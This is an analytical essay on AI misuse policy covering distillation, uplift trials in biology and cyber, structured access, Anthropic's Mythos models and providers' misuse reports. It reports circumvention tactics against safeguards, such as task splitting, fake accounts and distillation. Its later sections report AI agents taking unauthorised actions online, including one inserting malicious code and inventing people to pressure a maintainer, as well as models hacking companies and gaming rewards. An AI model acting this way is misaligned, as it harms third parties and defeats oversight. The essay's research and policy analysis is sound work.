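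Smaller models retain less of a larger model's ability when they are distilled from it, meaning trained on its answers. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME mathematics competition. Models distilled from it scored 72.6% with 32 billion parameters, 55.5% with 7 billion, and 28.9% with 1.5 billion. Distilled models may also do well on the tested subjects and worse elsewhere. Epoch AI doubts that distillation alone can teach a model to reason in many settings, because this usually requires large-scale reinforcement learning on the model itself. It guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold gap in computing power but doesn't close it.

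American companies want Washington to regulate distillation, according to Brookings' *Why Washington fears China’s open-source AI* (2026). Some Chinese commentators think the companies exaggerate its importance. A column on the news site ifeng, *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), points out that Moonshot's K3.1 Pro improved on K3 after Anthropic had strengthened its defences against distillation. Moonshot attributes K3's progress to its own design changes. This is reasonable evidence against the claim that Chinese laboratories depend entirely on distillation, but it doesn't show that the defences failed. Moonshot could have used answers it already had, and might have improved K3.1 Pro more with new ones.

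### Methods that pay off only at large scale

Withholding a method does little to stop small groups from misusing it if they couldn't afford to use it anyway. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested how the value of better methods changes with the size of the training run. They trained small models with and without particular improvements and measured how much computing power each version needed to predict text equally well.

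Most improvements helped by a similar factor at every size, and by less than tenfold in total. The transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design grew with scale, from 7.9 times the efficiency at an easy target to 29 times at a harder one. The gain from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data also grew with scale. When Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the computing budgets of 2023, they could account for a total gain of about 3,360-fold. The transformer contributed a factor of 352 and the better balance a factor of 3.7, together 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The largest models they tested had only about 29 million parameters, so the estimate for 2023 depends on trends continuing far beyond that size.

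*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* takes a different approach. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) collected scores on a broad knowledge test for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and fitted the equation

ln(y / (1 − y)) = a + b × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + remainder

where y is a model's score and C is the computing power that went into training it. The "period" term captures progress that the whole field shared, and the "developer" term captures any lasting advantage of one company. The estimate of b was 0.79, which means that ten times as much computing power would raise a score of 50% to about 69%.

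Computing power explained 80–90% of performance at the frontier. Over the period studied, the computing power behind the top models rose about 5,000-fold, while shared progress in methods was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in computing power. Technique mattered much more among smaller models, where some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others. The computing power needed to reach a fixed, modest score fell 50-fold among major developers. The data mostly predate reasoning models, which Epoch AI thinks brought a much larger gain in efficiency than most innovations.

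Both studies suggest that a secret training method is worth most to another large laboratory. Withholding it should therefore affect the race between developers more than the abilities of a small criminal group. Few small groups train models from scratch, but they can still benefit from the method if a large developer uses it and then releases its model's weights. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the benefit without paying for the training. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for home computers matched the best earlier models within a year. Restricting weights is therefore more important than restricting methods for limiting misuse by small groups.

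Discovering a method may take much less computing power than using it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the computing power used in the original experiments. Researchers could have developed about half of them with no more computing power than it took to train GPT-2, or with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. The inventors of the transformer used one machine with eight older chips. A small laboratory can therefore discover even a method that is useful only at large scale, so more groups might rediscover one that was withheld.

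The low figures may be underestimates, because Barnett could not count failed experiments and some papers left it to later researchers to show that an idea worked at large scale. Among innovations that took more than negligible computing power, the computing power used grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that trend continues, fewer groups will be able to rediscover new methods.

### Whether secretive laboratories lost ground

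Google DeepMind is the best-known laboratory to have tightened its publication rules. Its reported six-month embargo on some papers became public in April 2025. In Epoch AI's index of general ability, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 146.7 in June 2025, about the same as OpenAI's o3. In November, Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5, nearly four points above OpenAI's latest model, GPT-5.1. OpenAI caught up in December and led by April 2026, when GPT-5.5 scored 158.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6. The margins of error are several points wide, so the safest conclusion is that Google stayed close to the front.

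This counts against the idea that a laboratory falls behind by publishing less. DeepMind kept using the methods it withheld, and it could still read what others published. The embargo may have led some researchers to leave, but any loss was too small to distinguish from everything else that affected Google's models. OpenAI and Anthropic were also withholding important methods, so we can't tell from Google's results how a secretive laboratory would have fared against equally well-funded open ones.

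Openness doesn't seem to have ruined any AI developer. DeepSeek and Moonshot published weights and many technical details, and stayed within months of the leaders despite having much less computing power. Openness may also have brought them users and outside improvements. But how far ahead or behind a company is also affects its policy. A company that is behind has less to protect and can attract attention by giving its model away. Meta championed open weights in 2024, then released its Muse Spark model in April 2026 without publishing the weights. Comparing open laboratories with closed ones is therefore weak evidence of the policy's own effect.

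### The secrets that nobody matched

This record leaves out anything still secret, as does the list of secret discoveries in cryptography. Barnett's catalogue has the same gap because it covers only innovations in models whose developers described their training.

Counting only the withheld methods that others have matched could greatly understate the average delay. Suppose laboratories withheld ten methods three years ago, and others matched six of them after an average of five months, while the remaining four are still secret. Including those four at 36 months each raises the average from five months to 17.4, which is a minimum because their delays are continuing.

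The public record can also overstate how long others took to match a method, since a rival may have done so within weeks and kept it secret. GCHQ, for example, kept its work on public-key encryption secret.

Mertens and colleagues found that some companies remained many times more efficient than others across two and a half years of releases. This is indirect evidence that some secret methods went unmatched, because such differences should not have lasted if every useful technique had spread within months. But the "developer" term also includes better data, skilled engineers and training on a stronger model's answers, so it doesn't measure secret methods alone.

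Laboratories could give an independent body dated descriptions of the methods they withhold. That body could then compare them and report how often, and how soon, different laboratories reached the same method, without publishing any of the methods.

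## Experiments on how much knowledge and models add to misuse

Withholding a method reduces misuse only if the method, or a model built with it, would have helped someone do harm. Researchers estimate this added help, called uplift, with controlled trials. They give some participants a model, limit the others to ordinary internet searches, and set everyone the same proxy task, which is safe but requires some of the skills needed for an attack. Assessors score the results, ideally without knowing who had the model.

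Researchers compare the share of people who succeed with the model to the share who succeed without it, and report either the difference or the ratio. A rise from 1% to 4% is a fourfold uplift but adds only three successes per hundred people, while a rise from 50% to 75% is a 1.5-fold uplift and adds 25.

Most trials cover only part of an attack, which makes their results hard to translate into risk. If a hypothetical attack has five steps and a novice completes each one half the time, the whole attack succeeds 3% of the time. If a model raises the success rate of every step to 60%, the attack succeeds 8% of the time, a 2.5-fold uplift. But if there is a sixth step that 99 in 100 novices fail with or without a model, the attack still succeeds less than 0.1% of the time.

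### Biology trials

Early trials found little uplift. RAND compared 15 small teams planning fictional biological attacks, some using language models available in summer 2023, and found no significant difference in how workable the plans made with and without the models were, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). In 2025, Anthropic reported a 2.53-fold uplift from Claude Opus 4 in planning how to acquire a biological weapon. But some earlier trials of this kind had as few as eight to ten participants, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026).

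Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, some with a 13-hour time limit. Participants with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests that experts had also taken, novices with models outscored experts who had only the internet. The models alone often did better than novices using them.

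The commentary *Novice Uplift?* puts accuracy at about 5% without models and 17% with them, so participants with models still got most answers wrong. Only ten people answered the written and multiple-choice questions, so a few of them could have strongly influenced the result.

Results differed for physical laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from the summer of 2025 in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks modelled on creating a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the leading models of the time, with the programs that block dangerous requests switched off. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%).

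The ratio of success with models to success without them is 0.79, but its confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The models could have had any effect from cutting success by about three-quarters to more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

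The researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated a 1.42-fold uplift on a typical task, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with models got further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. But they found the models less helpful as the weeks passed, and both groups rated YouTube above any single model.

One explanation is that novices lacked manual skill, which text can't easily teach. But *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that the models had also given bad advice. In one task, participants had to choose materials before starting the laboratory work. The original analysis counted 56 people with access to models as having chosen correctly, because their requests included the right materials. Their notebooks show that only 29 used a combination and a method that could have worked.

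Twelve of those 29 succeeded, or 41%, while 12 out of 56 would be 21%. Manual skill was therefore probably a smaller obstacle than it had seemed. But the 29 may have been the more capable participants, so the others might not have done as well even with better advice. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes, so a repeat of the trial could find more uplift.

Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports AISI's finding that models made non-experts almost five times as likely to write workable instructions for recreating a virus. AISI also said that novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. A Los Alamos pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), had only ten participants, too few to settle how much AI helps with laboratory work.

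Gupta and colleagues ran the largest of these trials, for Amazon. They asked 527 non-experts to plan fictional chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used the model. The researchers counted an uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and equal to at least a tenth of the scoring scale, both when people planned from scratch and when they revised an existing plan. Only the radiological plans met this standard, and the biological plans showed the least uplift.

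Amazon then changed the model's training and filters, and the model no longer crossed the threshold in a second round of tests. The rule is strict enough to miss a real but modest uplift. Nobody can test such plans by carrying them out, so the scores are based on experts' opinions of what would work.

None of the laboratory trials above tested experienced biologists, who may be the first to gain a dangerous ability. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that, on a planning task, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 with models and 0.37 with only the internet, though even the best plans were not fully workable.

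### Cyber trials

Computer attacks are easier to test, because participants can attack a copy of a real network without harming anyone. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) had 157 people attempt three simulated attacks between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use AI chatbots. On the easiest attack, chatbots raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 points for people with technical backgrounds, but the effects across the attacks were generally not statistically significant. Almost nobody completed the two harder attacks, with or without chatbots.

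Novices gained most at the beginning of an attack. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI gave them enough basic skill or motivation to keep going. Half of the people with AI access had at least one request refused, so the trial partly measured the models' safeguards. Those safeguards may be easy to avoid. *Script Kiddie Uplift* tested ten models on eight tasks that a novice attacker might attempt and found that the models rarely refused when a task was split into small steps.

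RAND's results were out of date almost as soon as it published them. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (April 2026), Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program that can run commands itself as well as give advice. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The instructions contained no real cyber knowledge, and people stepped in only to restart stalled processes. The study had no control group, but one was hardly necessary for the attacks that almost everyone in the earlier trial had failed.

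More recent models can break into harder networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into its hardest simulated network in every completed run, without human help and with their cyber safeguards off. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. When a model can do the whole task, even someone who knows very little gets an uplift close to the model's success rate if they can use it without safeguards.

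People still add something in open-ended work. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, studied penetration testing, in which people attack a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. They paired 40 participants by experience and gave one member of each pair an AI agent running a DeepSeek model. Over eight hours, those with the agent averaged 66 points and those without it averaged 27. The person with the agent did better in 18 of the 20 pairs. If the agent made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 2,500 trials.

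The agent working alone scored 76 points but never reached the internal network. Thirteen of the 20 people with the agent reached the network, compared with three of the 20 without it. The highest individual score, 158, went to someone working without AI.

Yu and colleagues also found a problem with control, as fifteen people with the agent attacked systems outside the permitted area, compared with two without it. An AI tool can therefore increase harm even when its user has permission to attack and no wish to misuse it.

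### The marginal-risk framework

An uplift trial measures one part of marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out six steps for assessing this risk for open-weight models. Phishing emails, which trick people into revealing passwords or installing harmful software, show how the steps work:

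1. Identify the threat: who would send the emails, to whom and for what purpose.
2. Establish the existing risk. Criminals already write such emails themselves, or with closed models.
3. Establish the existing defences, such as spam filters and browser warnings.
4. Look for evidence of added risk: whether an open model lets criminals deceive more people despite those defences.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to whatever is new.
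6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, so that others can see where they disagree.

Kapoor and colleagues found that earlier studies had covered different parts of this list, and that for most kinds of misuse the evidence was too weak to show what open models added. They thought the added risk was considerable for fake intimate images but low for automated searches for software flaws. In a related *Science* article, described in Princeton Engineering's *For AI, secrecy often doesn't improve security*, several of the same researchers argued that the main obstacle to phishing is the protections in email services, browsers and operating systems, not the difficulty of writing the text. They accepted that limiting access might still be best in some areas.

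The newer trials provide much of the evidence that was missing from the fourth step, and most report their uncertainty. The cyber results have also made the low estimate for software flaws out of date. But each trial omits something that would affect the risk in practice.

| Trial | People | Uplift | What the trial left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | 1.42-fold on a typical task (0.74–2.62) | Obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory |
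| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | 4.16-fold in accuracy (2.63–6.87) | Physical work |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 | Material in one field of four | Carrying out the plans |
| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 | Mostly not significant | Agents that can run an attack themselves |
| Yu and colleagues | 40 | Average score of 66 instead of 27 | Novices |

All five trials compare people who have a model with people who have none. For a decision about open weights, Kapoor and colleagues wanted to compare a world with a particular open model to one where people can use only closed models and older tools. If a similar open model is already available, releasing another may add little even though both give a novice a large uplift. The trials also provide little evidence about the fifth step. RAND's challenges had no active defenders, and Sperisen and colleagues note that AI may be helping defenders at the same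 time.

### Removing dangerous material from training

Some developers have tried to reduce uplift by changing what a model learns while leaving the training method public. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The filtered models knew much less about the subject and showed no loss of unrelated abilities.

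The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on the kind of text that had been removed. The models still resisted relearning it after 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could withstand. This resistance matters most for models with open weights. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information that they were given in a prompt or found with a search tool.

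The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model of DNA that the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, also left some data out of its training. They excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the model performed poorly on such viruses as a result. Outside researchers later restored part of the missing ability with further training, so the exclusion hinders people with the right data and skills but doesn't stop them.

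Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot applied the idea to hacking by removing hacking data before it released the model's weights. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) describes the decision as coming amid growing fears of AI-powered attacks. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still well above the 33% scored by its predecessor, Kimi K3.

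Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57.5 points from one model to the next. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth. But it also doubled the share of the test that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, which could matter if those failures include the most damaging attacks. Moonshot's figures don't show whether they include those attacks, or how easily someone could restore the lost ability with further training.

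Much of the rise probably came from better general training. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the new model has the same base as K3 but received much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. Claude Mythos Preview's skill at hacking also came from general training. Developers can remove knowledge of particular pathogens because it sits in a limited number of texts and sequences, but hacking draws on ordinary programming skill, which they can't remove from a model they want to sell to programmers.

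These experiments weaken the case for restricting general methods to prevent biological misuse, because they suggest that developers can remove some dangerous knowledge from their models while researchers keep sharing the methods. They give much less reason to expect that removal would work for hacking. In both fields, developers have to choose to remove the knowledge, and someone who wants a dangerous model can use the same public method and keep the dangerous data.

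### How to test access to methods directly

All of this evidence concerns finished models and training data. None of the trials measured what people could do with a methods paper, which a laboratory needs to know before withholding one.

Researchers could test how much an unpublished training method helps by recruiting teams of engineers and giving each the same computing budget. A random half would receive the method, and the rest would have only the public literature. Every team would try to train a model to a set level in a harmless subject with checkable answers, such as mathematics. The researchers would record how many teams succeeded and how long they took. Among the teams receiving the method, some could get a short summary and others the full paper with code, to show how much protection comes from leaving out details.

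The trial would need about 80 teams in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 20% to 40%. If each team spent $50,000 on computing, as the Brown students did to copy GPT-2, the total would be about $8 million, excluding wages. At $50,000 per team, the trial would also miss methods that are useful only at large scale, which are the ones leading laboratories have most reason to keep secret.

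The method would also have to stay secret throughout the experiment, because a leak, or a rival publishing the same idea, would ruin the comparison. A laboratory would be giving something valuable to dozens of outside teams, who would still know it afterwards. It might agree to share a method it was about to publish anyway, but such methods are probably less valuable or less dangerous than those it keeps secret.

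Even a clear result would show only how much the method helps people build models. Criminals mostly use models that others have built, so researchers would need a second trial comparing people who have the improved model with people who have the best model available without the method. The effect on misuse would depend on both results and on whether the developer had removed dangerous material before others used the model.

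A conference could run a cheaper version. With the authors' consent, it could publish accepted papers on time but randomly assign each paper's code to be released either immediately or six months later. Researchers could then measure how soon other groups reproduced each result. This would show how much withholding code delays the reproduction of ordinary papers, but not what happens when a laboratory keeps the whole idea secret.

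## Deployment decisions and the misuse they have stopped or missed

Most people who misuse AI rely on models that someone else trained. A developer may therefore be able to prevent misuse by controlling its finished model, which would hinder science less than restricting research and publication on the method behind it. For example, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is public, but a company that trains a strong model with it can still choose its customers, monitor what they do and cut them off.

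### Structured access

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, explains why this approach gives a developer more control than withholding information does. People who have a trained model's file can copy and change it, but people can also use the model without having the file. A developer that keeps the model on its own computers can therefore set conditions on its use, allowing some uses and blocking others.

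A developer that can only decide what information to release has a harder choice, because anyone who knows enough to use a model well also knows enough to misuse it. Microsoft researchers faced this choice with DialoGPT, a chatbot that often produced offensive text. They published the model without the last piece of code it needed to generate replies. Users couldn't generate replies unless they found substitute code online, and those who found it could use the model without restriction. People can also pass information on, and its author can't take it back. Shevlane does not count GPT-2's staged release as structured access, partly because users could modify the versions they downloaded.

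Structured access needs two groups of controls. The first group, use controls, determines who may use a model and for what. The second stops users from altering or copying the model to escape the first. The table pairs the main controls with ways around them that Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes.

| Control | What the developer does | How some users got round it |
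|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Admits only customers who meet set conditions | Resellers, false identities and stolen access keys |
| Tiers of access | Gives stronger abilities to more trusted users | Moving to older models with weaker safeguards |
| Refusals | Blocks a request or passes it to a weaker model | Splitting up the work, or using another company's model |
| Usage monitoring | Keeps records and looks for suspicious patterns | Services that promise not to store any data |
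| Withdrawal | Bans an account or removes an ability | Opening new accounts |
| Limits on copying | Restricts the number of requests and hides the model's reasoning | Thousands of fake accounts, and prompts that extract the reasoning |

OpenAI's GPT-3 service was an early example. The company allowed some uses, forbade others such as spam, and judged the rest case by case.

One objection to structured access is that it concentrates power in companies that profit from selling the service. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules. He adds that giving everyone a model lets each person use it freely but gives nobody a say in how others use it. He also wants outside researchers to be able to study private models, for instance by sending the developer an analysis program to run and getting back the results. This would preserve some of the scientific benefit of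 openness, though the developer would still decide whose program to run unless a law required access.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. In the statement, which Willison quotes, the company said it first needed better safeguards to detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. In a May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), it said that no company yet had strong enough safeguards, and that releasing such a model without them would let almost anybody exploit flawed software far more cheaply and easily.

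Project Glasswing gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos so that they could repair their software first. Security Boulevard's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Restricted Mythos AI Cybersecurity Tool* (2026) names Apple, Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike among them. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries in June, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

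By late May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model in an earlier version. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,094, or 62%, were real and serious.

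Repairs went much more slowly. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects but could confirm patches for only 75, or 14%. Many reports were recent, and some patches may have gone unannounced. But maintainers, who are often volunteers, were also overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic expected people to trust figures it would not explain in detail. Five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck counted 202 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger and a larger number of withdrawn or duplicate reports. The ledger must be incomplete, since Mozilla alone had fixed more than 202 flaws. Still, the evidence suggests that defenders gained less from the head start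 than you would expect from the number of discoveries.

The access controls had also failed on the first day. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since Anthropic announced it. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Bloomberg's unnamed source said the group had not used it for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through an outside supplier's systems. When a model is limited to trusted organisations, weak security at any one of them, or at one of their suppliers, can let others use it.

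### How long the head start lasted

On 30 April, 23 days after the announcement, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in two of ten attempts. Mythos Preview had completed it in three of ten, a difference too small to rank the two models. No earlier model had succeeded. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected.

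Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public on 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 were the same underlying model, but Fable 5 passed risky requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic told Axios that it had tested Fable 5 internally and with outsiders before release. A week before the release, however, it had written that it had yet to develop the safeguards a general release would need. People outside the company can't tell whether those safeguards were almost finished by then or whether Anthropic lowered its standard.

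Open weights matter more for misuse because users can remove the safeguards. AISI measured a four-to-seven-month lag for open-weight models in computer attacks. At that pace, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. But AISI warned that the lag does not predict whether open models will repeat the sudden jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months.

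The limited release therefore gave defenders about three weeks before a rival had a similar model, nine weeks before the public had a filtered version, and probably several months before anyone could download an unfiltered one. A flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, so maintainers can patch many in a few months if they have enough people.

In June the US government ordered Anthropic to disable its latest models for foreign nationals, according to Guyana Inquirer. Anthropic objected that the order seemed to rest on a limited ability that GPT-5.5 also had. According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5 became unavailable and the company later restored access for a set of American organisations with the government's approval. Nobody could have withdrawn open weights in this way. But an order like this can also take a defensive tool away from hospitals and power companies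 abroad.

Anthropic still uses the two tiers. The public can use Fable 5.2, while security teams and life scientists can apply for Mythos 5.2, which is the same model with fewer restrictions. By default, Anthropic stores Mythos users' data for 30 days to check for misuse. On one test of scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to Fable's safeguards. That is a small difference for science in general, though it may be much larger in some fields, such as cryptography.

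### What misuse reports show

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes notable misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Five cases involved biological research that could have helped someone develop weapons. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists involved intended harm. Volz, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, likewise reported that the company could not tell whether the research was legitimate. The cases therefore show how well the controls worked against risky requests, but not whether they prevented anyone from developing a weapon.

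In the first case, Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application to make a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The request came through a platform that served dozens of researchers in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May, but the operator was back within days. The platform then used more permissive models for biology requests that Claude would refuse, and Claude helped edit the project's later documents.

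The filters worked better in the second case, where a researcher was planning experiments on bird flu in mammals. They blocked this work on Anthropic's stronger models, so the researcher used two of its weakest models for several weeks. Anthropic judged that these two models gave mostly clerical help.

The filters did not stop the other three projects. A reseller's customer had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. Two other researchers worked on toxins that might become medicines or weapons. Anthropic designed the filters to keep novices away from known biological weapons, so they mostly let this research through. The company reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

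Anthropic concluded that filters can't reliably identify a scientist's intentions, and that it can safely offer the most advanced biological abilities only to vetted users. Access then depends on who the user is rather than on what they ask. This may work well for researchers at known universities, but will be harder for those whose institutions the company can't easily check.

Some misuse did serious damage before Anthropic stopped it. A group with apparent links to Russian intelligence used Claude in attacks on more than 20 organisations, and stole over 300,000 identity records from a North African government agency. Criminals used one stolen access key for about three weeks. In Yemen, a group developing guided weapons got round some of Claude's refusals and test-fired a rocket, apparently without success. By the time Anthropic banned its accounts, the group had built simulation software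 that it could keep using without Claude.

Only one of these cases involved Anthropic's strongest models, and in that case someone copied a model's abilities through distillation. This may mean the stricter safeguards worked. But Fable 5 was available for less than three of the nine months covered, and the company could count only the misuse it detected.

OpenAI reported in October 2026 that it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns. Some of the Russian operators' claims had already spread far enough for officials to deny them, while the Iranian operators' AI-written comments seemed to attract little attention. Both campaigns combined ChatGPT with older tactics, so it is hard to know how much ChatGPT helped them or whether the bans did much to hinder them.

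### Why these reports can't give a rate of misuse prevented

Anthropic (2026) says it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months. The almost eightfold rise could mean more misuse, better detection, more customers or more fake accounts per offender. The totals include accounts banned for breaking any of the company's rules, such as the ban on using Claude from certain countries.

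To estimate how much misuse the bans prevented, we would need to know two other quantities. Let p be the share of harmful projects that the provider detects in time, and r the share of those that continue with another tool. The share prevented is then

p × (1 − r)

A provider that reports stopping 100 harmful projects could have prevented most of the misuse attempted or very little of it, because it sees neither the projects it missed nor most of what people do after it bans them. In a hypothetical case with 125 harmful projects in total, if 20 of the 100 continued elsewhere, the provider prevented 64% of the total. If there were 1,000 projects and 80 of the 100 continued elsewhere, it prevented 2%.

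The calculation also leaves out people whom the safeguards discouraged from trying. It doesn't show whether the model would have made a blocked project more dangerous, though uplift trials can help with that. Providers also choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic says its examples are notable rather than typical.

Outside testers could stage misuse attempts without warning the provider's monitoring team, then count how many the team caught. That would give an estimate of p for the tactics they tried. To estimate r, competing companies would have to compare records of banned users, which raises privacy problems and would still miss anyone who switched to a model running on their own computer.

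### Rival models, open weights and theft

A developer's controls apply only to its own models. The virus researchers' platform used a competitor's model to get around Claude's refusals, and one Chinese group working on electronic warfare ran its own model alongside Claude. Strict controls at one company can therefore push misuse to a less careful one, much as limits on research can push the research elsewhere.

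Releasing a model's weights removes most of these controls and cannot be undone. Users can often retrain the model to stop refusing, though they may not need to. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task in AISI's tests, the testers asked again. AISI and CAISI also tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 before its weights came out. TechInformed reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations, but Moonshot still released the weights.

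People can also steal a model or copy its abilities. The users who got into Mythos Preview could use it, but there is no public evidence that they took its weights. There is better evidence of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Anthropic says that Alibaba used thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect over 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026. It says that Claude's safeguards do not carry over to models trained on its answers. It also reports that copying general reasoning can help a model gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking, even if few of the copied answers concern those subjects.

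Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos, which only vetted customers could use, so limiting who can use a model may protect it from copying as well as misuse.

These objections are serious, but most of them apply to research limits too. Research limits might add a delay before less careful developers can build a strong model at all.

### Harm before or outside release

A decision about who may use a model comes too late to prevent any harm the model does during testing. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a security exercise that the institute ran 122 times in July with several models. In ten runs, AI agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the internet, and Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer,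 who rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and deliberately given the agents internet access. The harm occurred outside ordinary use, but not strictly before release, because Anthropic had already supplied Mythos 5 to selected customers. The controls on those customers were irrelevant because no customer was involved.

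Companies have had similar accidents. Anthropic found four incidents in security tests where a configuration error let Claude reach the open internet, although its instructions said it was in a simulation. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Claude models hacked three companies and that OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In both Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests, the models ran without safeguards used on public versions.

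In November, Mills (2026) reported in *AI employees sound alarm* that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. More than two dozen sources described the debates. Some employees thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. Because the sources were unnamed and the models are secret, outsiders can't judge how dangerous the models are. But the spokesperson conceded the main point, that restricting customers is not enough.

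### Security and testing, or silence about methods

Nobody caused these incidents by reading a paper, so defenders of open research can reply that the remedy is better security and testing. OpenAI and Anthropic already kept important training methods to themselves, and their models still attacked real systems. After its own incident, AISI decided to require a specific reason for giving a model internet access, monitor tests as they happen, and check that models can solve each task in the intended way. It published an update on its security changes in October. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it was analysing its own incidents and AISI's in depth.

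Secrecy could make such problems harder to fix. Mills reports that more capable models get better at gaming their rewards through reinforcement learning, sometimes by bypassing safeguards. Outside researchers are more likely to find out why if they know how companies train their models.

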